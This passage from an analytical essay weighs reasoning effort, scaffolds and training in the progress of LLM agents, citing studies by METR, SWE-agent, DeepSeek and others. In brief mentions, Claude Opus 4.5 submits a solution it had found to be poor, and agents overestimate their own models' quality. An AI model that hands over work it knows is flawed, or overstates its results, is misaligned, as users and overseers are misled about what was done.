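Cuadron and colleagues checked the judge by having four experts score 20 of the trajectories, and the experts' scores correlated strongly with Claude's. But the sample is small, and the agreement shows only that Claude applied the scoring rules much as people did. The rules also give some odd scores. An agent that tries the same failed repair over and over gets a perfect 0 because it waits for a result each time, so the loops that ruined so many runs in 2023 would count as healthy behaviour. An agent that finishes without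 testing its work gets a 10. Untested repairs are more likely to be wrong, so part of the link between the score and failure comes from penalising untested work.

The judge also had different evidence for different models. Claude could read R1's reasoning in full, but it could judge o1 only by its actions because OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was itself one of the 19 models.

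Another problem is that weak models tend to overthink more and fix fewer issues. Small Qwen models trained to imitate R1 averaged 6.7 for overthinking, and ordinary Qwen models of the same sizes averaged 5.0. These models would fix few issues however they divided their time between thinking and acting, so a correlation across models of very different ability cannot show that overthinking caused the failures.

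Comparisons between more closely matched models give little sign that reasoning training leads to overthinking. R1's overthinking score was similar to V3's. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 2.28, and Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 2.31.

In the study's own test of reasoning effort, o1 did better when it thought for longer, contrary to what the study's title suggests. With high effort, it fixed 29.1 per cent of the issues at a cost of $1,400, and with low effort it fixed 21.0 per cent for $400. Its overthinking score was also slightly higher with low effort, at 2.8 against 2.4, which suggests that the score measures a failure to check one's work more than an excess of thought.

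The score was still useful for choosing between attempts. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower score, it fixed 27.3 per cent of the issues for $800. With three attempts, it fixed 30.3 per cent for $1,200, which was slightly better than one attempt at high effort and cost less.

The largest improvement came from native tool calling. At high effort, o1 fixed 29.1 per cent of the issues when it had to follow a format described in the prompt, and 47.7 per cent when it could request tools the way OpenAI had trained it to. Its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. The gain of almost 19 points is more than twice what o1 got from extra reasoning. Cuadron and colleagues doubted that tool calling alone could explain the whole gain, because it raised o1's score only from 36 to 41 per cent on a separate test of tool use over several turns.

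Some of what looked like faulty reasoning in o1 was probably a mismatch between the model and its interface. o1-preview and R1 both launched without native tool calling, so early tests may have made reasoning models look like worse agents than they were.

### One model with thinking on and off

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning avoids the other differences between V3 and R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model to make this easy, because its thinking mode was optional. Anthropic reported that the mode notably improved performance in mathematics and science, but its documentation at the time recommended leaving extended thinking off for "routine agentic tasks", among other uses (Anthropic, 2025).

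The scores published at launch support that advice. With extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 62.3 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news article about the model, gives 49.2 per cent for R1 and 49.3 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, though companies used different scaffolds. Skill at fixing software was evidently separate from skill at hard mathematics. The news site Data Phoenix pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed both of those models, and o1, on AIME, a mathematics competition.

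However, Claude could stop to think in that software test, because Anthropic had given it a version of the "think" tool. In a separate comparison of 30 runs with the tool and 144 without, the tool improved results by 1.6 per cent on average. The effect was small but too consistent to attribute to chance.

Anthropic also tried the tool on τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, follows a company's rules and changes its records. These are the shares of tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed:

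| Setup | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| No extended thinking and no "think" tool | 37.0% | 78.3% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 77.0% |
| "Think" tool | 40.4% | 81.2% |
| "Think" tool with examples of how to reason | 57.0% | Not reported |

Extended thinking helped Claude a little on the airline tasks and not at all on the shop tasks, which have simpler rules. Claude still did its extended thinking before it had seen the customer's records, whereas the "think" tool let it reason about each result as it arrived. That may be why Claude did better on the shop tasks with the tool.

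The large gain came from adding examples of how to reason about an airline customer's request. Anthropic did not report testing those examples without the tool. They may have worked by giving Claude something useful to write, or by explaining how to apply the airline's rules, which could have helped without any extra writing. Anthropic has since improved extended thinking and now recommends it over the "think" tool in most cases, so the weak results of early 2025 partly reflect when the model could think.

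In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine tests of programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs. They compared no reasoning with high reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, and low with high reasoning effort for o4-mini. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning did not improve accuracy.

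The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that higher effort *reduced* accuracy in most runs, but the count doesn't establish harm. If reasoning made no difference and each comparison came out better or worse by chance, about 18 of the 36 would show no improvement, and 21 could easily occur by chance. The count also treats a one-point gain the same as a twenty-point gain. The result is good evidence against a large benefit on every kind of agent task, but there could still be a large benefit on some.

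Turning thinking off made almost no difference in one test of security agents. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, ran two large models on 171 subtasks from 40 hacking challenges. The model alias3-max solved 97 subtasks with thinking on and 96 with it off, and Mistral Large 4 solved 93 either way.

The agents had only five steps for each subtask, and the test's makers had already divided each challenge into guided parts. That left little room for planning or recovering from a bad start, where reasoning ought to help most. The results for whole challenges hint at this, since alias3-max solved 17 of the 40 with thinking on and 13 with it off, although Mistral solved 14 both times. Each model made one attempt per subtask, so a difference of four challenges could easily be chance. The paper comes from Alias Robotics, which makes alias3-max and had reason to show that leaving thinking off had not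 handicapped the models it compared with its own.

### What a model keeps with thinking off

As with the early Claude Code, a model with thinking turned off keeps what it learned in training. If it has practised finding its own mistakes through written reasoning, it may have learned to make fewer of them, or to choose a better first action, even when it writes no reasoning. So if turning thinking off barely changes the scores, the chain of thought added little on those tasks, though the training that produced it may still have helped a great deal.

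The gap between the two modes could instead overstate how much worse an agent performs when it is built on an ordinary model without reasoning. If a company trains a model almost entirely with thinking on, the model might do unusually badly with thinking off. Experimenters could judge this if they knew how the company had trained both modes, but companies rarely publish that.

An agent can also reason with thinking switched off. It may explain its next action before requesting a tool, keep a to-do list or write comments in a program. This text stays in the record and can guide later steps. The agent in the shop might write "Sunday must not count in the weekly average" beside its edit and reread it after running the program. AutoGPT's short thoughts guided its later steps in the same way, so an agent with thinking off today may still do everything that AutoGPT did.

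Finally, a model does some work internally before it writes anything. Mayoral-Vilches built a small model that can classify a text without generating any. It recognised its own refusals with 96.5 per cent accuracy without writing, and with about 77 per cent when it had to write out its verdict. The result shows that a model can make some useful judgements without writing, though Mayoral-Vilches had trained this one specifically for quick decisions, and spotting a refusal is much easier than planning a repair.

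A 2026 study estimated that GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes when it had to answer without a chain of thought. This is far below the horizons of agents from the same period, but the study tested question answering, in which the model gets everything it needs in the question and answers once.

The three-minute figure does not limit how long a task an agent could complete without a chain of thought, because an agent gets new information after every action and can divide a long task into short steps. Most steps in repairing the shop's program, such as running it, reading the error and opening the file, would take a person less than three minutes. A model that could silently do three minutes of human reasoning at every step might finish a task lasting hours. It would fail where a single step needed longer thought, such as working out why the weekly figure was wrong. It might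 also fail at steps that need no deep thought, if it misread a screen or used a tool incorrectly.

### Where more reasoning helps

Later studies varied reasoning effort on many more kinds of task. *OccuBench* (2026) tests agents on professional work, with a language model simulating the workplace. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives agents scrambled tools, and in a harder version the tools change partway through. *SWE-Test* (2026) asks agents to find inputs that expose security faults in software, and *MBABench-2.0* (2026) has them build financial spreadsheets. Each row below compares one model at its lowest and highest tested settings:

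| Task | Model | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (OccuBench) | GPT-5.2 | 54.7% (no reasoning) | 82.2% |
| Professional work (OccuBench) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| Scrambled tools (ScrambleToolBench) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 100% |
| Scrambled tools that change midway (ScrambleToolBench) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 90% |
| Security faults, with feedback (SWE-Test) | GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 38.3% |
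| Security faults, without feedback (SWE-Test) | GLM-5.1 | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| Financial spreadsheets (MBABench-2.0) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.9 points | 90.1 points |

The largest gains came when an agent had to work out how its surroundings behaved, especially when something it had learned stopped being true. The 2023 agents had a similar difficulty and often carried on with a plan after the environment had shown that it would not work. More reasoning made Gemini's searches for the right tool fail less often, while the number of tokens it used per solved task hardly changed. Each setting was tested on only 20 sequences of five tasks, but a rise from 10 to 90 per cent is too large to dismiss.

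GPT-5.2's gain of 27.5 points is the best evidence here that a chain of thought can matter a lot on varied, realistic work. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 3.6 points on the same tasks, but its lowest setting still allowed some reasoning. The first bit of reasoning may help much more than the last, or Claude may do more of its reasoning outside its chain of thought. The simulated workplace also adds some noise, because an agent that took the same steps could get different results depending on which language model ran the simulation.

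Feedback mattered even more than effort in finding security faults. GLM-5.1 solved 25.0 per cent of the tasks at low effort with feedback, compared with 18.3 per cent at high effort without it. An agent that can try something and see the result has less to work out in advance. Without feedback, GLM-5.1's success rate fell from 6.7 per cent at low effort to 3.3 per cent at medium effort, but with 60 trials at each setting, that is a difference of only two tasks.

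Extra reasoning can also make a first attempt more reliable when an agent builds something from scratch. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build a web application where teams post and discuss notes on a shared board. The agents built the same application 90 times, and Mehta checked 14 features by hand. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a perfect application on the first try in 5 of 18 runs at a high effort setting and in 16 of 18 at the next setting up. The number of corrections a person had to ask for fell from 16 to 3, and the typical cost rose by 9 to 29 per cent.

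A browser tool for testing the application, by contrast, added 42 to 68 per cent to the cost of Opus 4.7's runs without making them more reliable. But most of the faults were in installing the software or packaging it to run on another machine, and the tool could only check pages that were already running. The study therefore shows only that more effort helped more than this particular tool. Mehta acknowledges that a tool for testing the packaging might have caught many of the same faults.

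The benefit of higher effort disappeared when Mehta added a paragraph asking for an attractive design, with only one run in six perfect at either setting. Including those runs, the totals are 6 perfect runs of 24 at the lower setting and 17 of 24 at the higher. The design runs took place several weeks after the others, and one person graded everything, so timing or grading may explain some of the variation. In the plain runs, Claude produced about as many tokens at the higher setting (45,000) as at the lower (46,000), so it is hard to attribute the improvement to a longer chain of thought. Both settings also involve a good deal of reasoning, so the study doesn't test how Claude performs without it.

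More reasoning seems to help little on work that a model already does well or that someone has divided into short guided steps. Fable 5.1's 3.2-point gain on spreadsheets and the security agents' level scores fit this pattern. More effort does not necessarily improve an agent's judgement of its own work either. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), agents built and validated their own predictive models over 140 runs. Higher effort improved only some measures of quality, and its clearest effect was on how many resources the agents used. The agents often overestimated how good their models were, and higher effort did not reduce this.

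*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents failed some tasks at high effort that they solved at low effort, even where higher effort solved more tasks overall. The extra reasoning may not have caused these failures, because an agent that attempts the same task twice could succeed once and fail once by chance. Only repeated attempts at each effort level would show whether reasoning or chance was responsible.

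Reasoning seems most likely to actually hurt performance on tasks that require precise movement. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) had models control an agent in simulated rooms by choosing how many metres to move and how many degrees to turn. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 got better at describing what they saw and at planning household tasks, but worse at walking to an object and at centring it in their view.

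Peng and colleagues suggest that too much reasoning disrupts simple actions, but they did not test why. This can't be true of all reasoning models, because trained reasoning clearly did not prevent o3 from moving precisely. In the same study, o3 centred its view on the target in 64 per cent of attempts, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-4o. This doesn't show that reasoning helped o3, which is also a newer model with other advantages.

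Reasoning can also hurt an agent's performance by using up its token allowance. Mayoral-Vilches had a small security model answer 84 questions by searching a database of incident logs. Each reply could contain up to 1,536 tokens with thinking on and 256 with it off. The model answered 30 questions correctly with thinking and 26 without. After Mayoral-Vilches removed the ready-made security alerts from the database, the model answered only 5 correctly with thinking and 10 without. In this harder version, it gave a valid final answer to just 8 questions with thinking, compared with 70 without. A larger allowance might have reversed the result, but each question would have cost more.

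## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

If the agents of 2023 failed because of a poor scaffold (the software around the model) and not an inadequate model, the same model should perform much better when only the scaffold is improved, without new training or a longer chain of thought.

A scaffold affects an agent's work at almost every step. It sets which commands the model can use and how much each one does. It supplies the error message when a command fails, and may prompt the model again when a reply is malformed. On long runs, it trims old results from the prompt and may store them in a memory, as AutoGPT did. It can also prompt the model for several possible actions and carry out only the best. In the shop, the model might have left Sunday out of the weekly average instead of setting it to zero if the scaffold had prompted it to propose three repairs and compare them.

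### SWE-agent's interface for GPT-4 Turbo

Programmers work in editors with search boxes, line numbers and warnings about mistakes, but early programming agents often had only a bare command line. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models needed software designed for them too. They read the model's attempts at a few practice issues to find what had gone wrong, then changed the interface but not the model.

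Their scaffold has commands for searching, viewing and editing files. A search returns at most 50 matches, and if there are more, the scaffold prompts the model to narrow the search. The viewer shows 100 lines of a file at a time. An edit replaces a range of lines, and the scaffold immediately shows the model the new version. If the edit would introduce a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, the scaffold discards it, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. The scaffold also shortens all but the last five command results to one line each.

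The team tested a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 on 300 issues from SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes. They then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Interface | Issues fixed |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Edits without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search that shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
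| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Every past result kept in full | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| Ordinary command line only | 11.0% |

A difference of three points is only nine issues and could be luck. But the agent solved 23 fewer issues without the edit command, which is hard to attribute to luck. Adding a search tool that showed matches one by one, as many editors for people do, left the agent worse off than having no search commands at all. It tended to look through every match and use up its budget.

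The edit command matters because of the loops that ruined many runs in 2023. More than half of SWE-agent's runs on the full SWE-bench included at least one failed edit. An edit had a 90.5 per cent chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2 per cent once the first try had failed. Part of that fall must come from some edits being harder than others. Still, a syntax check can stop some mistakes before they damage the file, including the kind of misplaced backslash that GPT-4 Turbo never managed to correct in METR's tests. Better software could therefore have prevented some of the early loops without improving the model's reasoning.

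Even with the interface, the agent still failed to solve most of the issues. In about half of the failed runs, it wrote a repair that was wrong or too narrow, and in another 23.4 per cent it made a series of failed edits. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues doubted that a larger budget would help much, because the successful runs usually finished quickly.

### How METR adapted its scaffold to o1

METR ran most models in Modular, a basic loop that gives the model Python and a command line and trims the prompt slightly. Kwa and colleagues used different software for o1-preview and o1, which had seemed poor at acting as agents.

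When METR first evaluated o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, neither did better than the best public model it had already tested. But METR could not confidently say how capable they might become with more work, because it had seen strong reasoning and planning, substantial gains from small changes to the scaffold, and many failures that looked fixable.

METR developed a scaffold called Triframe for o1-preview. Before each action, the scaffold calls the model once for advice on strategy. It then makes several parallel calls to propose actions and further calls to rate the proposals against one another, and carries out only the highest-rated proposal. METR followed this design with o1, using a plan, six possible commands and two rounds of scoring. In the shop, one proposal might be to set Sunday to zero again and another to read how the program calculates the weekly figure. The ratings give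 the model a chance to reject the first proposal before it does any damage.

A reasoning model could plan, think of alternatives and compare them in its own chain of thought, and o1 did this well enough on mathematics problems. But o1 still benefited from a scaffold that laid out these steps one by one, which suggests that its training had not fully taught it to do the same when choosing actions.

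Even with this help, o1-preview was not clearly a better agent than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no thinking mode and ran in the simple loop. On METR's main set of software tasks, which take people from a minute to about 30 hours, the average success rates were:

| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Simple loop | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Simple loop | 46% |
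| o1-preview | Adapted for the model | 44% |
| o1 | Adapted for the model | 54% |

Reasoning training was therefore not enough by itself to produce a capable agent. It may still have been necessary, since o1 did best of the four models once it had suitable software.

Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time getting good results from o1, and about as much on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models. The simple loop may therefore have suited Claude better than GPT-4, which would exaggerate the difference between them.

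The reasoning models' trouble with tools was also uneven. METR's reviewers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script by issuing a separate command for every line, whereas o1-preview edited files efficiently on the same task. Some of the trouble came from the format in which the models had to request tools. US AISI and UK AISI had to work around o1's malformed tool calls, and in the overthinking study, native tool calling sharply raised o1's score. Lack of practice with particular interfaces seems to have limited o1 more than any general inability to use a computer.

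### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

By 2025, companies had put a lot of work into the scaffolds they sold. If that work had made agents capable, a strong model should do noticeably worse without those scaffolds. In February 2026, METR compared two of them with its own scaffolds, which it had not tuned to either company's models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe.

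Neither product was clearly better. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 the longer time horizon in 50.7 per cent of samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, so Triframe was probably slightly better for GPT-5, though the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 had not shown major improvements either.

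The products also had some faults. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, even though there was no user. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspected that the model tended to avoid unchecking items on its list.

People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, stepping in when something goes wrong, but METR's tasks allowed no such help. METR's integrations with the two products were also still a little rough. To check whether Claude Code's token limit was too low, METR raised it from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result hardly changed.

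The result for Opus 4.5 counts strongly against the view that agents were held back mainly by their scaffolds. The ReAct loop dates from 2022, before AutoGPT. METR's version has better tools than the original, but the basic loop was evidently good enough for one of the best models of late 2025. Weaker models may still have needed more support. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so the best scaffold may depend on the model.

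Programming scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) fit this explanation. GPT-4o fixed 23.2 per cent of issues in SWE-agent and 38.8 per cent in Agentless, which follows predetermined steps instead of letting the model direct the work. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 per cent across three scaffolds, a narrower range even though it covers two models. GPT-4o apparently did better when a programmer had chosen the steps, while the later models could choose their own.

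*AgentSynth* (2025), a test of computer use, shows a similar pattern. Adding a scaffold with planning and self-checking roughly doubled the success of two weaker models on the easiest tasks: o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model. Training in reasoning had therefore not made this support unnecessary for o4-mini.

### Where scaffolds still help

The advantage of a good scaffold does not always shrink as models improve. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in a ReAct loop and in two scaffolds that plan first. On GAIA's Level 2 questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, or by 14 points when those runs counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold,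 but the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most on these questions.

All five models ran with reasoning turned off, so the planning scaffolds may have helped by making the models write out reasoning that they would otherwise have done in a chain of thought. The ReAct loop also had a different web tool, which could account for some of the gap.

Scaffolds can also change how a model tries to solve a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied agents that reproduce the results of published research. Opus 4.5 read results from images 3 per cent of the time in Claude Code and 62 per cent of the time in another scaffold, CORE-Agent. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task was solvable in at least one of the scaffolds tested. Choosing the best result for each task overstates the effect of changing scaffolds, because a second attempt in the same scaffold might also have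 succeeded. But failure in a single scaffold is still weak evidence that a model can't do a task.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, makes the best recent case for an elaborate scaffold. It separates directing an agent from doing the task. A controller assesses what the run has established, proposes next steps, evaluates which is worth the resources it would use, and sends the chosen work to workers (other calls or agents). It keeps a short account of progress and looks up earlier results when it needs them. The comparison agent had the same model, workers and budget, but chose each action in a single call with the whole history in context.

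The separate controller gave the higher score in all 12 combinations of model and test. Three of the four tests were reasoning problems that the workers attempted without tools. The fourth, ProgramBench, is closer to ordinary agent work. The agent gets a program it can run but not read, along with its documentation, and has to rebuild it. These are the average shares of hidden tests that the rebuilt programs passed:

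| Model | Separate controller | Direct control | Company's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.5% | 63.7% | 58.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 65.5% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.7% | 46.9% | Not tested |

Part of GPT-5.5's gain may come from making more model calls. Each agent could make up to 1,200, but with direct control GPT-5.5 stopped after about 18 per cent of them, while the separate controller used nearly all of them with every model. But more calls alone are not enough to raise scores much. With direct control, Opus 4.8 roughly doubled its calls when its allowance rose from 400 to 1,200, and its score increased by less than three points.

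The controller also needed a large call budget to outperform direct control. With 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 per cent with the controller and 62.7 per cent with direct control. This is compatible with METR's results, since a simple loop can be enough for a strong model on many tasks, while extra direction becomes useful on very long runs. All three models in the Meta study could already reason well, so it provides little evidence of how the same scaffold would have affected GPT-4.

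### A 2023 model in a later scaffold

The most direct test would run the GPT-4 of spring 2023 and a 2025 model on the same tasks, each in both AutoGPT and a good scaffold from 2025. No available experiment is an adequate substitute. METR ran the original GPT-4 in its later Modular scaffold, where it completed 23 per cent of the main software tasks, half the October Claude's rate in the same scaffold. GPT-4 therefore still failed most of the tasks in a later scaffold, but without a matching run in AutoGPT, the result does not show how much the scaffold helped.

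SWE-agent comes closer, because it compares two interfaces with the same model, GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023. The better interface raised the model's score by seven points, or by nine when neither prompt included a worked example. That is a large relative gain, but the agent still failed to resolve more than four in five issues.

In another early comparison, METR (2024) tested agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised success on moderately easy tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own changes to the prompts and tools, together with extra computing power during runs, added less. METR made only a modest effort, so better software could add more.

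Scaffolds look more valuable when measured in computing power. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that a scaffold called LATS improved results about as much as using ten times more computing power in training. Kwa and colleagues cite growth rates at which computing power for training doubles every six to ten months, so a tenfold increase would take 20 to 33 months. But models also improved through better training methods, which this comparison leaves out.

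Test scores allow a rough estimate of how much the scaffold contributes. On SWE-bench Verified, moving GPT-4o from SWE-agent to Agentless raised its score by 15.6 points, about a third of the 45.9-point gap between its SWE-agent score and o3's 69.1 per cent. On WebArena, the 2024 agent built on a GPT-4 model scored 21 points higher than the original GPT-4 agent, also about a third of the 64-point gap between the original agent's score and the human score.

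Neither calculation fully isolates the scaffold's effect. GPT-4o came out in 2024, OpenAI tested o3 in its own setup, and the later WebArena agent may have used a newer version of GPT-4. Building a scaffold for a particular test can also raise an agent's score without making the agent much better at other work. A third is therefore a plausible guess for these two kinds of task, but probably too high for tasks that no one had designed a scaffold for. Some of that third may be reasoning in another form, since many scaffolds work by making the model plan, check its work or compare alternatives.

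## What training reports and developers say taught models to act

Better scaffolds may explain about a third of agents' improvement on some tests, which leaves most of it to the models and their training. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed little about that training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives much more detail about how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published similar detail about Kimi K2, a model it trained to act as an agent but released without a thinking mode.

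### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started with V3-Base, which had learned only to continue text. From it, DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, using nothing but reinforcement learning. Each training step went roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek took 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and had the model write 16 answers to each. A template asked for the reasoning first and the answer second, but gave no advice on how to reason.
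2. A program checked the answers. It compared the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, and ran computer programs on test cases. An answer also earned a reward for keeping to the template.
3. The program compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
4. Training made the text of the better answers more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely, within limits on how far one update could change the model.

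The third step uses this formula, in which rᵢ is the reward for answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

The result, Aᵢ, is the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

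The checks covered only the final answer and the format, so nobody had to write examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, much like the backtracking Lightman's team had seen in o1.

DeepSeek says these habits emerged by themselves, but V3-Base, the base model, had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. It could already solve some of the competition problems, so training had some correct answers to reward. The longer answers were also partly due to DeepSeek doubling the maximum length at step 8,200, when R1-Zero's answers suddenly became longer and better.

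R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. It published scores for each one, and these are some of them:

| Model | Training added | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | SWE-bench Verified | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9% | 46.6% | 43.2% | 12.2% |
| Dev1 | A fresh start from a few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0% | 71.7% | 39.6% | 6.7% |
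| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 44.6% | 25.6% |
| Dev3 | Examples of reasoning, general writing and software engineering | 78.1% | 78.1% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% | 49.2% | 53.3% |

Aider is a set of programming exercises in which a model has to edit files. R1-Zero did very well at competition mathematics but solved few of these exercises. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the Aider score by 19 points between Dev1 and Dev2. The next stage added another 19 points, which DeepSeek credits to the general writing and software engineering examples. R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero at mathematics, but it solved more than four times as many of the Aider exercises.

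### What R1 still did worse than V3

In the paper's first version, DeepSeek reported that R1 was worse than V3 at function calling, multi-turn conversation, complex role-playing and producing JSON. Apart from role-playing, an agent may need all of these skills at every step. DeepSeek planned to explore whether long chains of thought could improve them.

In a later version of the paper, DeepSeek wrote that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. It expected to fix this in the next version of the model because an environment for practising tool use was "not hard to build". DeepSeek had earlier hoped that reasoning would improve tool use, but now planned to train tool use directly, though a developer can do both. R1's May 2025 update improved function calling, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*.

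A program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, but testing a repair to real software takes much longer, and the model cannot learn from its attempts until the tests finish. DeepSeek therefore did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, and says this is why R1 was not a huge improvement on V3 at them. METR's time horizons for the two models fit that explanation.

A company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults, so these admissions are more credible than most of what developers say about their models. They are also fairly direct evidence that learning to reason at length did not teach R1 to act.

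### Rewarding a whole agent run

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 survey, distinguishes conventional reinforcement learning for language models from training for agents, which make a series of decisions in a changing environment that they can only partly observe. R1's method needs little modification to train agents. The developer collects 16 trajectories instead of 16 answers to a question.

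A developer could train an agent on the shopkeeper's faulty program by making 16 copies and letting the model work on each one separately. One run might take eight tool requests and another 40. A hidden test would then check whether each copy still crashed on Sundays and whether its weekly average was right. The developer would compare the 16 runs using the same formula, and training would adjust the model's reasoning and tool requests, but normally not the text the tools returned.

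An agent that set Sunday to zero and stopped would get no reward, but if it then noticed the low weekly average and undid the edit, it would get the same reward as if it had made no mistake. Training can therefore encourage an agent to recover from errors even if nobody has told it how, and even if it writes little reasoning.

A single reward at the end of a long run gives little information about which steps mattered. If an agent takes 39 sensible actions and then deletes a file it needs, training discourages all 40 actions. Only comparing many runs can separate the good steps from the bad one.

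Training also requires some successful runs. An agent that gets 80 per cent of its steps right and never corrects a mistake completes a 20-step task about 1 per cent of the time. About five in six groups of 16 runs would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them. At 95 per cent accuracy per step, almost every group would contain both successes and failures.

So a modest improvement in accuracy per step can let an agent learn from practising a task that was previously almost impossible to learn. Better base models, clearer tools, worked examples and long reasoning could all provide that improvement. Long reasoning may in this way have made it possible to train agents, even if they later needed less of it to do the work.

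InfoQ (2025) reported that OpenAI built Operator's model from GPT-4o and trained it both to reason and to operate a computer. OpenAI later switched Operator to a model based on o3 but kept the GPT-4o version in its API (MSPoweruser's *OpenAI Switches Operator to New o3 Model, Keeps GPT-4o for API*). This suggests that OpenAI came to see a reasoning model as the better starting point, but o3 was also newer and better in other ways.

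OpenAI found that o3's performance kept improving as the company put more computing power into reinforcement learning. Because OpenAI trained o3 in both reasoning and tool use, this finding does not show how much each contributed to the model's skill as an agent.

Isa Fulford, who worked on ChatGPT agent, told Sequoia Capital that people often made several requests in one conversation with deep research, which ran on a version of o3, and that this didn't always work well. Fulford thought the newer agent was much better at it. R1 had a similar weakness and was worse than V3 at long conversations. Deep research and R1 were both good at reasoning towards a single result, but that skill apparently did not carry over to working with a person over several turns.

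### Kimi K2, an agent model without long thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and described it in the launch announcement, *Kimi K2*, as a "reflex-grade model without long thinking". If agents need a long chain of thought before they act, K2 should have been a poor agent.

Moonshot gave K2 a great deal of practice with tools. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report, says that records of people planning and using tools over many steps are rare in ordinary text, so the company generated its own. It collected over 3,000 real tools from the software site GitHub and had language models invent more than 20,000 others, for uses such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents with different sets of tools and wrote tasks for them with explicit success criteria.

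Most of this practice was simulated. One language model played the user, while another system imitated the tools, tracked what each request changed, and sometimes produced partial failures. Another model judged each trajectory against the criteria, and Moonshot trained K2 only on the successful ones. For programming, where simulation might be too unrealistic, the agents ran real code in isolated environments.

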